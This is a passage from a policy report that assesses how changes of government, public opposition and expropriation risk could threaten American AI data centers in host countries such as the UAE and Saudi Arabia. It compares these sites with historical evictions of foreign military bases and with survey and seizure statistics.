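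The ruling family was divided at the time. Three months earlier, King Saud had taken back control of the government from his brother Faisal with the support of reformist princes. Nobody can prove that the quarrel caused the decision, but a king with rivals had good reason to show nationalists that he was independent. The break ended in 1963, when the kingdom accepted a squadron of American fighters at Dhahran while Egyptian troops were fighting in neighboring Yemen.

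In Uzbekistan, Islam Karimov gave several warnings before he evicted the Americans in 2005. After Washington criticized the killings in Andijon, his officials restricted night and cargo flights and complained about payments and environmental damage. In July he invoked the clause that gave the Americans 180 days to leave, and the last of them left in under four months. The equivalent warnings at a data center would be slower visas, new inspections and arguments over the power bill.

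### Kyrgyzstan, Niger and Syria

The American air base at Manas, in Kyrgyzstan, survived two uprisings. When protesters drove out President Askar Akayev in March 2005, the fees and business from the base made up 5 to 10 percent of the country's economy. Russia, China and their Central Asian partners soon called for American bases in the region to close. The new president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, kept the base and obtained more money for it. In February 2009, with about $2 billion in Russian aid on offer, he announced that it would close. Four months later he agreed to let it stay as a "transit center" and raised the rent from $17.4 million a year to $60 million.

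A second uprising removed Bakiyev in April 2010. The interim government accused his family of profiting from fuel contracts at the base but still extended the lease, so the deal survived both revolutions. Almazbek Atambayev was elected president in 2011, in the country's first peaceful transfer of the presidency. He declined to renew the lease, and the base closed when it ran out in 2014.

French troops left Niger in December 2023, five months after the coup. Washington avoided calling the takeover a coup until October and tried to keep its two bases. In March 2024 a spokesman for the generals declared the military agreement with the United States illegal. Russian military trainers arrived in April and moved into part of an air base in Niamey that the Americans were still using. In May the two governments agreed that the Americans would leave by September 15. American troops left Niamey on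 July 7 and Agadez on August 5, according to AFRICOM's *U.S. Withdrawal from Niger completed* (2024). They left behind non-sensitive equipment that was impractical to move. For about three months, American troops had shared an airfield with troops from a rival that the host had invited, which would be a much worse position for people guarding model weights.

France also gave up its bases in Senegal, but after an election. Bassirou Diomaye Faye, elected president in 2024, said that foreign bases were incompatible with sovereignty, and French forces handed over their last one in July 2025. Senegal has changed governments by election since 2000, so it fits poorly with Cooley's view that established democracies keep basing agreements.

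Syria's new government surprisingly let Russia keep its air base at Hmeimim and its naval base at Tartous open during a year and a half of talks, even though Russian aircraft had bombed the rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and Moscow had given Assad refuge. In August 2026 the government announced a memorandum of understanding under which Syria takes over the civilian airport and a commercial berth at the port, and the military sites become joint training centers within three months (Al-Monitor, *Syria and Russia reach deal on future of Tartous and Hmeimim bases*, 2026). A Syrian source said that Russian troops would remain (Ynetnews, *Russia to retain forces in Syria as Hmeimim, Tartous become joint training*, 2026). Oweis, in *Syria and Russia save face with deal on military bases* (2026), sees the deal as a bargain in which Moscow keeps access and Damascus regains authority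 over coastal areas that had been closed to it. The terms are vague enough that Russia may still lose most of what it had.

### The cases side by side

In the table, "loss" means the departure of the foreign forces. The guest is the United States unless the table says otherwise.

| Host | Trigger | Months from trigger to loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Shah leaves, January 1979 | About 1 | Abandoned in haste, equipment left running |
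| Uzbekistan | Killings in Andijon and U.S. criticism, May 2005 | 6 | Eviction through a 180-day clause |
| Libya | Coup, September 1969 | 9 | Agreed exit, six months before expiry |
| Niger | Coup, July 2023 | 12 | Agreed exit after the host revoked the agreement |
| Saudi Arabia | Decision not to renew, March 1961 | 13 | Exit at expiry |
| Senegal (France) | New president, April 2024 | 15 | Agreed exit |
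| Kyrgyzstan | Second uprising, April 2010 | 50 | Exit at expiry |
| Philippines | Marcos flees, February 1986 | 81 | Senate rejects a new treaty |
| Kyrgyzstan | First uprising, March 2005 | No loss before the second | Higher rent, new name |
| Syria (Russia) | Assad flees, December 2024 | No loss by August 2026 | Reduced rights, joint training centers |
| Spain | Franco dies, November 1975 | No loss | One air base given up, others kept |
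| Greece | Junta collapses, July 1974 | No loss | Shorter terms, later closures |
| South Korea | Free elections conceded, June 1987 | No loss | More host authority, shared costs |

Ten of these triggers were the fall of a dictator or a government. Foreign forces left within two years in three cases (Iran, Libya and Niger) and after four years or more in two others. In the remaining five, they were still there at the next upheaval or at the end of the record.

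Even three in ten probably overstates the danger, because people remember the dramatic cases. A list like this one starts from famous evictions and adds a few survivors for contrast. American forces stayed in Turkey after the military coups of 1960 and 1980, and in Portugal after the 1974 revolution, but these cases get little attention because the bases remained. Adding them would lower the figure to three in thirteen, and a full list of coups, revolutions and transitions in host countries would very likely lower it further. The same bias affects how people remember individual cases. In Libya, the base agreement was already nearing its expiry date when the revolutionaries took power, so the American departure was less clearly an eviction than it looks.

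How a government falls does not reliably predict whether a foreign base survives. Armed men took power in both Niger and Syria, but only Niger's new rulers ended the basing deal. The outcome seems to depend on what the new rulers needed. Syria's wanted Russia's diplomatic cooperation and had a ruined country to rebuild, Kyrgyzstan's wanted the rent, and Aquino's government in the Philippines wanted protection from its own army. Niger's generals had another patron available, and Libya's new rulers had oil money. But this explanation was made after the fact, and nobody has tested it on cases chosen in advance.

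### Which causes apply to a data center

New rulers want to look different from the old ones, and closing a foreign base is an easy way to do it. Closing a data center would be a weaker gesture, but new rulers could still attack the deal as the old rulers' private business, as Kyrgyzstan's interim government did with the fuel contracts.

Concessions that were symbolic at a military base could be serious at a data center. Marcos won Philippine flags, commanders and perimeter guards at the American bases, but American forces kept working inside. At a data center, whoever guards the entrance also decides who can reach the machines. An operator that conceded control of security to satisfy a new government's pride might lose more than one that gave up a fifth of the compute.

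Pressure from neighbors and rivals carries over well to AI data centers, with China in the role that Russia played in Central Asia and France played in Libya. It worked best when the rival had something to offer in exchange, such as aid, jets or soldiers. A Gulf government that could get enough Chinese chips would be in the same position as Bakiyev in 2009. Without those chips, it would lose far more by closing an AI campus than Niger did by closing a drone base, because the drones mostly served the Americans.

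Leaders have used foreign bases to demand more money, but this precedent applies only partly to data centers. Kyrgyz President Bakiyev could more than triple the rent because the United States needed an airfield close to Afghanistan. Abu Dhabi could do the same only if one AI developer came to depend on the site for a large part of its computing capacity, since Washington can respond by withholding chips.

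Corazon Aquino's main reason for keeping the American bases in the Philippines hardly applies to data centers. American forces could protect her from a coup, and the bases agreement brought her army helicopters and training. A data center can't defend a ruler, so a frightened Gulf government would have less reason to protect the AI campus than its American bases.

Expiry dates are an underrated cause of base closures. At Dhahran and Manas the host let the contract run out, in Libya the host ended it a few months early, and in the Philippines a constitutional deadline forced a decision. Expiry lets a new government end a deal without breaking a promise. The only publicly known expiry date for the Abu Dhabi campus is the one on G42's import permission, but the private contracts must contain others.

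Except in Iran, the countries operating the bases had between four months and a year or more to leave once they knew they had to go. That would be enough time to move chips. The newest Nvidia systems put 72 chips in a rack that weighs about a ton and a half, so the 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 would fill about 490 racks and weigh some 730 tons, or ten loads for a large military transport plane. A full 1-gigawatt site, with perhaps 500,000 chips, would need about 135 flights. Transport would therefore be a smaller obstacle than getting the host's permission. Libya did not want to keep the Air Force's equipment, but a new Gulf government might want the chips more than anything else on the site.

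Britain's base on the Suez Canal is a closer parallel to a data center than any American base because civilians staffed it after the troops left. Under a 1954 agreement with Nasser's government, British troops would leave Egypt and civilian contractors would maintain the depots for seven years. The last soldiers left in June 1956. When Britain and France attacked Egypt that autumn, Nasser interned the contractors. He canceled the agreement at the start of 1957 and kept the stores. Because Britain's attack caused the loss, the case is weak evidence about ordinary political change, but it shows how exposed civilians at a strategic site are once the two governments become enemies.

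### Succession in the Gulf monarchies

None of the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) has fallen to a revolution or a military coup since 1971, although Iraq occupied Kuwait for seven months in 1990 and 1991. That is about 330 country-years without a regime change, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9 percent a year, or 9 percent over a decade. The real uncertainty is larger, because a shock such as a collapse in oil prices could hit all six at once. Other monarchies in the region also have a much worse record. Iraq's fell in 1958, Libya's in 1969 and Iran's in 1979, and British or American forces left all three countries within about a year.

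Changes of ruler are more common. The six states have had more than a dozen since 1971, and none ended a foreign basing agreement. Foreign forces stayed even after palace coups, when a new ruler needs outside support more than his predecessor did. Sultan Qaboos of Oman overthrew his father in 1970 with British help, and British forces kept their airfields there until 1977. Hamad bin Khalifa Al Thani deposed his father as emir of Qatar in 1995, and within a year the country began building Al Udeid, now the largest American base in the region.

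In the UAE, the rulers of the seven emirates elect the president, and they have always chosen the ruler of Abu Dhabi. When Sheikh Khalifa died in May 2022, they elected his half-brother Mohamed bin Zayed the next day. Sheikh Mohamed had been running the country for years, so little changed. In 2023 he made his son Khaled crown prince of Abu Dhabi and his brother Tahnoon a deputy ruler. Tahnoon chairs G42, the country's most important AI company. When Khaled inherits, his uncle will control G42, and Khaled may keep him there or replace him with someone he prefers.

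Saudi succession has been rougher. The family deposed King Saud in 1964, a nephew murdered King Faisal in 1975, and King Salman replaced two crown princes between 2015 and 2017 to make his son Mohammed heir. The crown passed among the founder's sons for more than sixty years. Crown Prince Mohammed would be the first king from the next generation, so custom gives little guidance about who should follow him.

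Foreign governments kept their agreements through all of this, but some Saudis lost a great deal. In November 2017, five months after he became crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman had hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen detained in a Riyadh hotel in what the government called an anti-corruption campaign. Officials said the settlements were worth more than $100 billion, and the state took stakes in some of the detainees' companies. A foreign AI company in the Gulf could keep its contract through a similar struggle but end up with a new, unfamiliar partner.

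## Public opposition to foreign bases and data centers

A new ruler has more reason to turn against a foreign site if the public already dislikes it, as the 1981 Greek election showed. But surveys in countries that host American forces suggest that most people mind the forces less than the protests imply. Data centers are also unpopular in many places, mainly because of the electricity, water and land they use, and Americans strongly oppose even American-owned ones.

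### What people in base-hosting countries think

In late 2018, for *Outside the Wire* (2020), Allen, Flynn and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 14 countries with American forces, including Germany, Japan, Turkey, the Philippines and Kuwait. They asked what respondents thought of the American forces in their country, the American government and the American people. They also asked whether respondents, or their relatives and close friends, had met American service members or earned money from their presence.

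Most people had done neither. Among them, the most common opinion of the troops was neutral or mildly favorable everywhere except Turkey, where it was very unfavorable. Their opinions of the American government were much worse, and in nearly half of the countries the most common was "very unfavorable". People can therefore tolerate a base while disliking the government that operates it.

People who had met American service members were about 15 percent more likely to view the troops positively. They were also somewhat more likely to view them negatively, and less likely to have no opinion. In the researchers' model, contact was associated with 78 percent higher odds of a positive opinion rather than a neutral one, and 29 percent higher odds of a negative opinion rather than a neutral one.

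People who earned money from the American presence, by contrast, were less likely to dislike the troops but no more likely to like them. Having a friend or relative who earned money from it had a larger effect, reducing the probability of a negative answer by about 13 percent.

These results may partly reflect who chooses to mix with Americans. Allen and colleagues reply that people can't control whom their friends meet, and that people whose friends had contact with Americans also tended to have better opinions. But people tend to choose friends who think as they do, so this weakens the objection without removing it. The researchers accept that they haven't shown that contact changes opinions.

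The same team repeated the survey in 2019 and 2020. *The Political, Economic, and Cultural Effects of the United States' Overseas Military* (Allen, Martinez Machain and Flynn, 2020) reports that countries with more American troops had more protests. Contact, crime and economic reliance on the base predicted protest better than age or income did. Living near a base seems to lead some people to support it and others to oppose it.

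Activists don't always persuade the residents of base towns. In *Activist Disconnect*, Claudia Kim and Taylor Boas describe an online experiment with residents of such towns in South Korea and Japan. Residents responded most to pragmatic arguments and to concrete information about what a base expansion would do. Other common activist tactics had little effect and may have backfired. Opponents of a data center would probably persuade more of its neighbors by talking about their water supply than by talking about imperialism.

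### When protest changes policy

Large protests against U.S. bases have failed in some countries and succeeded in others. Andrew Yeo's book *Activists, Alliances, and Anti-U.S. Base Protests* (2011) attributes the difference to what he calls the security consensus, the shared view among a host's political elite of how much the country needs its security relationship with the United States. Activists find nobody in power to work with unless the elite is divided, in which case they can win over the doubters.

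By the 1980s, some Philippine politicians opposed the American bases and officials were studying commercial uses for the land, so activists had senators they could try to persuade before the Senate voted on the bases in 1991. In South Korea, the government demolished houses in farming villages near Pyeongtaek in 2006 to expand an American base, despite a long campaign by residents and activists.

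Japan provided a better test of Yeo's theory, which is one of the few theories of base politics to have made a forecast that others could check. A new party took power in 2009 after promising to move the Futenma air station off Okinawa. Yeo predicted in 2011 that the government would keep most of the station's functions on the island, and it did.

Ng (2015), in *The 'Security Consensus' and the US Military in Japan and Asia*, raises several objections to Yeo's argument. The consensus is hard to measure separately from base policy, so a government that keeps its bases may count as united for that reason alone. The movements also had different goals, since the Filipinos wanted to expel the Americans while the Okinawans and Koreans mostly wanted smaller bases and better terms. Yeo also judges success by formal agreements, which neglects resistance to carrying them out. The Japanese and American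 governments agreed in 1996 to close the Futenma base on Okinawa within five to seven years, but it is still open, and in 2014 Okinawans elected a governor who obstructed its move to a new site on the island. Kim, in *War over framing*, argues that the contest between activists and the media to define the issue also affects the outcome.

Ng's point about implementation applies strongly to data centers, because a large campus needs new permits and grid connections at every phase. Opponents who can't cancel the deal can still delay the next building. Yeo's main argument probably applies too, but the elite's agreement on data centers may be easier to break, because an opposition party that turns against a data center puts investment and some tax revenue at risk rather than the country's defense, as it would by turning against an alliance.

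### Opposition without a foreign owner

Data centers can attract strong opposition in the United States even without foreign involvement. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of Americans opposed one in their area in March 2026, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant. When Gallup asked opponents why in April, half cited the use of resources such as water and energy, about a fifth cited local quality of life, and a similar share cited higher bills and other costs. Most supporters cited jobs and other economic benefits.

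Opinion can also change quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported that opposition rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. These figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and a quarter did. Americans' views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over the same months, and heavy AI users opposed local data centers about as much as people who never used AI.

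A randomized experiment by University of Virginia researchers seems to conflict with this. The experiment, run for the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but treated a proposed data center as a question about the whole AI industry. Both findings could be right if distrust of the industry sets the general level of opposition while local worries, such as electricity bills, drive the recent rise. Annenberg's data can't settle this, because liking a product is different from trusting the companies that make it.

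Distrust of the industry would matter abroad because much of the industry is American, but that distrust need not be nationalist. In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), a protester at a Philadelphia rally in August 2026 called the firms behind data centers "unaccountable tech companies" that were expanding surveillance. A protester in Chile or Ireland could make the same complaint about the same firms.

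Data centers are more popular in most other countries than in the United States. TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds* reports a survey of 15 large countries by the polling company Public First. Support for building more was 26 percent in the United States, about a third in Britain, Germany and France, 65 percent in India and 74 percent in Nigeria. Public First (2026) calls strong opposition uniquely American "at the moment". Support may be higher in India and Nigeria because people there have seen fewer data centers, in which case it could fall as construction spreads, as it has in the United States.

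### Canada as a test

Canada is a useful test because it hosts both American and domestic companies and pollsters have repeatedly asked Canadians about data centers. The Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) found that two-thirds would oppose a data center where they live. When a poll by Abacus Data let people answer that it would depend on the details, 39 percent did and only 34 percent were opposed, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Majority of Canadians think AI data centres will raise electricity prices*.

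Leger began polling for *AI Data Centres* (2026) two days after Meta announced its first Canadian AI data center, in Alberta. In Alberta, 31 percent of respondents strongly opposed AI data centers in their province, compared with 22 percent nationally. This gap is weak evidence of a backlash against an American company, because strong opposition was nearly as high in British Columbia, Manitoba and Saskatchewan, at 28 percent. The Alberta sample also had only 125 people, with a margin of error of about nine points. Total support in Alberta, 44 percent, matched the national figure.

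Canadian ownership has not prevented protests either. The Western Standard reports that Vancouver-area residents protested against two data centers planned by Telus, a Canadian telecoms company.

Canadians mind foreign control of some industries when pollsters ask about it. In a poll on critical minerals, they considered losing sovereignty over them a bigger threat than losing investment and jobs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadians say losing sovereignty over critical minerals is a bigger risk* (2025). The question may have prompted the worry, but an opposition politician could prompt it too. No published poll seems to have described the same data center to two groups and changed only the owner's nationality, so any estimate of how much foreign ownership adds to opposition is a guess.

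### Protests in host countries

Protests against American-owned data centers have mostly followed the same pattern as those in the United States.

| Host and project | Main complaints | Objections to foreign ownership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile: Google, Santiago | Water from an aquifer during a long drought | Minor; some activists spoke of "extractivism" | A court partly reversed the permit in 2024, and Google promised a new design cooled by air |
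| Uruguay: Google, near Montevideo | Water, during the drought of 2023 | Significant; protesters spoke of pillage by large companies | Google built a smaller site cooled by air |
| Mexico: Microsoft and others, Querétaro | Water shortages and power cuts | Minor | Construction continued |
| Ireland: several American companies, Dublin | Electricity, climate and housing | Minor | The grid operator halted most new connections around Dublin for several years |
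| Netherlands: Meta, Zeewolde | Farmland and renewable electricity | Some anger that Facebook would take Dutch wind power | Meta canceled the project in 2022 |
| Malaysia: many foreign operators, Johor | Water and electricity | Little sign of any | The state tightened its approvals |
| India: Google, Visakhapatnam | Land, water and electricity | Minor; critics also attacked public subsidies | The project went ahead |

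Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 23,000 people, is the closest case to a change of government ending a data center deal. Its council approved Meta's plan in December 2021. In March 2022 a local party that opposed the plan came first in the council election. National politicians were also turning against the plan, and the national government owned some of the land. Meta suspended the project that month and dropped it in July. It had not started building, so it could withdraw at little cost.

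In Uruguay, protesters used the slogan "It's not drought, it's pillage" against farming and forestry companies as well as Google. Tap water in Montevideo had become salty, and the government revealed how much drinking water Google's planned data center would use only after a researcher went to court. The secrecy made the foreign company look privileged. Google then changed the cooling system and kept the site, which would have been harder if people had objected to the company's nationality.

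Data centers used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in one recent year, up from 5 percent a decade earlier, according to the Irish Examiner's *Irish people surveyed want data centres to be powered completely by renewable*. The article reports on a poll that also covered Germany, Spain, Switzerland and Britain. Only 4 percent of the 5,032 respondents would give data centers priority in an energy shortage. The campaign groups that paid for the poll asked about power, water and cost, and Beyond Fossil Fuels' *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe* (2025) contains no result on foreign ownership. But 56 percent of respondents wanted operators to disclose their clients, so many people do care who uses a site.

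These seven protests stopped, shrank or delayed new data centers, but none closed one that was already running. An established site therefore looks fairly safe from this kind of opposition, but a campus that needs years of expansion, like the one in Abu Dhabi, would be vulnerable if its host allowed such protests.

### Digital sovereignty

Nationalism has influenced who controls computing more than where companies build data centers. Digital sovereignty, meaning national control over the computing a country relies on, had been a European policy goal for years. It became urgent in 2025, when President Trump was threatening Europe with tariffs and demanding Greenland from Denmark, and Europeans began to ask whether Washington could cut off the computing they relied on.

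In spring 2025, the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied that it had cut off the court. In June, a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data. France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November, and in January 2026 the European Parliament called for less dependence on foreign technology.

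Opposition has also extended to ownership. In late 2025 the American company Kyndryl agreed to buy Solvinity, a Dutch company whose cloud hosts the system that citizens use to log in to government services. Dutch legislators and digital-rights groups objected because Solvinity's new owner would be subject to American law. The Dutch dispute over the Zeewolde data center three years earlier had mostly been about land and wind power.

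People who want digital sovereignty usually want more data centers at home. The European Commission plans to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. Canada's government wants a fully Canadian-based AI service, and 46 percent of Canadians told Leger that the data centers for it would be a good thing, while 37 percent disagreed. Among supporters of new data centers surveyed by Conjointly, a market-research firm, 65 percent of Australians and 49 percent of Americans chose keeping data in the country as a reason. These samples had only a few hundred people.

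An American operator abroad is more likely to face pressure to give up control than to leave. In France, the technology companies Orange and Capgemini set up a joint company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's cloud software for public bodies, so that American staff would not operate it. A similar arrangement at a frontier AI data center would satisfy local demands and keep the site open, but it would weaken the US government's control over the installed chips.

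### What data centers share with bases

Much of the anger at foreign bases is about the people stationed there. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Kim's *Base Towns* notes that large protests often follow crimes attributed to American personnel, even though opinion of the American military is positive or neutral in many host countries. E-International Relations' *Review* of the same book describes Korean and Japanese campaigns about AIDS and the "decadent culture" that soldiers would supposedly bring. A data center has no soldiers, fighter jets or bars outside its gates, and the noise from its cooling fans and generators affects only close neighbors.

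A data center also has fewer local supporters than a military base. The United States spent $8.1 billion on its military presence in Germany in the 2020 fiscal year, and some of that money went to local builders, shopkeepers and landlords. Most finished data centers employ a few hundred people, and 57 percent of Canadians told Abacus that data centers don't create enough lasting local jobs to justify the resources they use. In the survey of base hosts, people who knew somebody with an income from the American presence were less likely to object to it, which suggests that these local ties reduce opposition. An operator could get a similar effect by paying for local water systems or cheaper electricity.

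Foreign bases and data centers can both seem to give foreigners special privileges. A base has its own laws and guards, and a data center may have tax breaks, secret contracts and priority access to electricity. The Logic reports that 48 percent of Canadians opposed public subsidies for building and running data centers. Both kinds of site can also make the host country a target, as when Iran threatened Gulf data centers in 2026.

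Military use could make a data center a political issue in its host country. A German peace activist told Allen and colleagues that having American drones based in the country had increased opposition to the bases. If a host's public learned that a local data center was running AI for an unpopular American war, it might see the data center as a military base, even if no soldiers were stationed there.

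### Opinion in the Gulf monarchies

Very little is known about what people in the Gulf think of the AI campuses, and there seems to be no published poll of Emiratis or Saudis about them. Kuwait is the only Gulf monarchy in Allen and colleagues' survey. Along with Poland and the Philippines, it was one of the few countries where even people who had no contact with the Americans and no income from them mostly viewed the American government favorably. But an American-led coalition freed Kuwait from Iraq in 1991, so its people have an unusual reason for gratitude.

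A new poll in the UAE or Saudi Arabia would be hard to interpret. Both countries ban protests and political parties and jail critics, so people have good reason to give safe answers. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the UAE's population, so a poll of residents there would mostly measure the views of people who can't vote and whom the government can deport.

Public opinion can still influence a ruler who fears it. In a poll for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy in late 2023, 96 percent of Saudis agreed that Arab countries should cut all contact with Israel because of the war in Gaza. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has since made a path to a Palestinian state his public condition for recognizing Israel. He had strategic reasons too, but he seems unwilling to go far against Saudi opinion on Israel. An American AI company that worked openly for the Israeli military could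 cause him a similar problem.

Consumers don't need permission to boycott a company. During the Gaza war, many people in the Middle East boycotted American brands, and the Kuwaiti company that runs Starbucks cafés there cut about 2,000 jobs in March 2024. A boycott would do less harm to a data center whose customers are companies on other continents.

Kuwait's elected parliament used to be another route for public opposition to foreign projects. In 2008 the government agreed to a $17.4 billion joint venture with the American company Dow Chemical, then canceled it within weeks under pressure from members of parliament who called it a waste of public money. Kuwait later paid Dow about $2.2 billion in compensation. The emir suspended the parliament in 2024. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a legislature with comparable power.

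Street protests have been rare, and the largest, in Bahrain in 2011, did not threaten an American site. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the U.S. Fifth Fleet, but the protests were about political rights, discrimination and corruption. Saudi troops and Emirati police helped the king stay in power, and the fleet remained.

Household electricity may be a more likely source of trouble, as it is elsewhere. Gulf citizens have long received cheap power as part of an unwritten bargain with their rulers, and demand peaks in summer, when air conditioning is hard to live without. Kuwait imposed rolling blackouts in some districts in 2024 and 2025. A government that kept an AI campus running through such cuts would give even citizens who are not hostile to America a grievance. It could calm them by diverting power from the campus without ending the deal.

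## How often governments seize or renegotiate foreign investments

Most statistics on expropriation count only forced transfers of ownership, which are rarer and easier to see than other breaches, so they understate how often host governments go back on their terms. For example, they leave out cases where a government diverts a data center's power to households during a heat wave, because the investor still owns the data center.

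### Counting seizures

The usual counts follow a method that Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, devised around 1980. He searched State Department reports, business periodicals and newspapers for cases in which developing countries forced foreign owners out. He counted all the cases in one country, industry and year as a single "act", however many firms were involved. One huge oil company in Peru therefore has the same weight as 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka (Kennedy 1992, *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*). A measure based on value would be better, but companies often keep the value of seized property confidential.

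Kobrin's figures run to 1979. Michael Minor extended them to 1992 in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992* ("LDC" stands for less developed country), and Christopher Hajzler covered 1993 to 2006. Hajzler and Rosborough (2016) continued the figures to 2014 in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*.

| Period | Compiler | Acts | Acts per year |
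|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1969 | Kobrin | About 135 | 14 |
| 1970–1979 | Kobrin | About 425 | 42 |
| 1980–1992 | Minor | Fewer than 20 | About 1 |
| 1993–2006 | Hajzler | About 50 | 3 to 4 |
| 2007–2014 | Hajzler and Rosborough | 116 | 14 to 15 |

The peak year was 1975, with 83 acts. Some of the increase after 2006 may come from better reporting, because Hajzler could search online news and arbitration claims that didn't exist in Kobrin's time. The number of acts has fallen again since 2011. Venezuela accounts for almost a quarter of all acts since 1990.

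In Hajzler and Rosborough's data for 1990 to 2014, 44 developing countries took foreign property and 92 did not, with 162 acts in 3,400 country-years. Resource industries account for 44 percent of the acts and public utilities for 11 percent, or about 18. The chance that a developing country seized something in its utilities sector was therefore roughly 0.5 percent a year, or 5 percent per decade. The rate must be higher for countries that had foreign-owned utilities to take, and lower for any single company among several. The average is still far below the 2.4 to 2.8 percent a year at which authoritarian hosts evicted American forces in the RAND study's examples.

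### Why seizures peaked in the 1970s

A few governments carried out most expropriations. Kennedy, whose total is slightly higher than Kobrin's and Minor's, attributes 374 of 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985 to 28 of the more than 300 regimes in 79 developing countries. Nineteen of the 28 came to power by force or through a violent struggle for independence. They typically replaced a government with close ties to a former colonial power or to the West, and they regarded both that government and its contracts as illegitimate. Mass seizures followed if the new leader was a committed nationalist with a loyal army and faced no major foreign threat.

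Four of these leaders (Nasser in Egypt, Qaddafi in Libya, Mengistu in Ethiopia and Khomeini in Iran) were breaking ties that a deposed monarch had formed with Western countries. A revolution in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would be much like these, though a new government there would still have Iran as a neighbor and might want American protection. Kennedy's figures can't be used to estimate how often revolutions lead to mass seizures, because he started with regimes that had carried out mass seizures.

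Kobrin gave four reasons for the decline:

- By 1976 governments already owned most of the mines and oil fields.
- Memories of colonial rule were fading.
- Officials had learned to tax and regulate foreign companies instead of taking them over.
- Debt had made countries more dependent on foreign capital.

The first reason should not reassure AI companies, because their data centers are a new kind of asset that hosts have not yet had a chance to take. The third suggests that a competent government will use its own rules to squeeze a foreign company, which the counts don't include.

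Minor expected seizures to remain rare because governments were selling state companies and promising to protect investors. Kennedy disagreed, warning in 1992 that foreign companies were regaining control of sensitive industries through privatization and that this could provoke a new wave of expropriation, especially in Latin America. Venezuela and Bolivia later took back oil, gas and telecommunications companies, which fits his argument. But seizures of natural resources have also risen and fallen with commodity prices, so Kennedy may have been partly lucky in his timing.

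### What predicts a seizure

The evidence partly supports the worked example, in which a secure ruler had less reason to seize an investment. Li (2009), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investment*, examined 63 developing countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies took foreign property less often than autocracies. Autocrats were least likely to take it when they had held power for a long time and faced strong political constraints. Democracies were most likely to take it when leaders changed often and faced few constraints. Esberg and Perlman (2021), in *Covert Confiscation*, also report Nathan Jensen's finding that political risk insurers charged less for investments in democracies because the executive there was more constrained.

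Gulf rulers have long time horizons but face few constraints. The main check on them has been the ruling family. An Israeli foreign ministry official interviewed in Liptrot (2024) described Saudi Arabia as an exception to sudden policy reversals, because a council of princes decides together and one prince can replace another without much change. That description fit better before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman pushed his rivals aside. If Li is right, the crown prince's age (he was born in 1985) lowers the risk to foreign companies, but his freedom of action raises it.

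High commodity prices also raise the risk of seizure. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied oil nationalizations worldwide between 1960 and 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and institutions were weak. This held even when the researchers compared each country only with itself at other times. In their model, a company can't credibly promise to pay high taxes after a boom, and a government can't credibly promise not to seize the company. Duncan (2006) found that high real prices also predicted takings of copper and bauxite mines, in both rich and poor countries.

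Chip rents matter to a data center as the oil price does to an oil field, and they can also jump, as rents for Nvidia's H100 did in 2026. If a host had leased land and power at a fixed price, its tenants would keep the gain. Tying the host's income to the price of compute would reduce the temptation to seize or renegotiate the investment. A host company that owns the chips, as G42 may, already gains from higher rents.

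Governments in a financial crisis have tended to seize less foreign property, perhaps because they need foreign lenders. Michael Tomz and Mark Wright found that expropriations and defaults on government debt came in separate waves, with seizures concentrated in the 1970s and defaults in the 1980s. A collapse in oil prices would hurt the Gulf states badly, but this record suggests that they would be more likely to raise fees or delay payments than to seize a data center.

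Rachel Wellhausen argues that companies react most strongly when a government mistreats a firm from their own country, because they see it as a warning about themselves. A government with investors from many countries therefore risks less by mistreating firms from one of them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have investors from all over the world, but the leading suppliers of advanced chips and models are American. Seizing Oracle's assets would alarm Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and the Gulf states could not easily replace all of them.

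Corruption makes a deal more vulnerable. Hajzler and Rosborough used expert ratings of investment risk and corruption to explain the number of seizures in each five-year period from 1990 to 2014. Weak protection for investors predicted seizures only in countries with above-average corruption. In their fullest model, each additional point on a 12-point scale of investment risk nearly doubles the expected number of seizures in a country that scores 5 out of 6 for corruption. At a score of 3, the increase is about 11 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ratings may be partly circular, since experts probably give worse ratings to countries that have recently seized investments.

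In Hajzler and Rosborough's theory, new governments can present a seizure as the cancellation of a corrupt deal. In 2013 Guinea took back an iron-ore concession from the company BSGR after allegations that the previous dictator had sold it for bribes. The theory applies most to contracts that the public can't read, such as the Gulf AI deals. The UAE does well in most corruption rankings, but the index Hajzler and Rosborough use also measures "suspiciously close ties between politics and business", which fairly describes a company whose chairman is the president's brother.

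Other studies conflict on whether democracy would make a data center safer. Facundo Albornoz, Sebastian Galiani and Daniel Heymann found that democracies were more likely than dictatorships to expropriate industries that employ few workers, and data centers employ fewer workers per dollar invested than almost any other industry.

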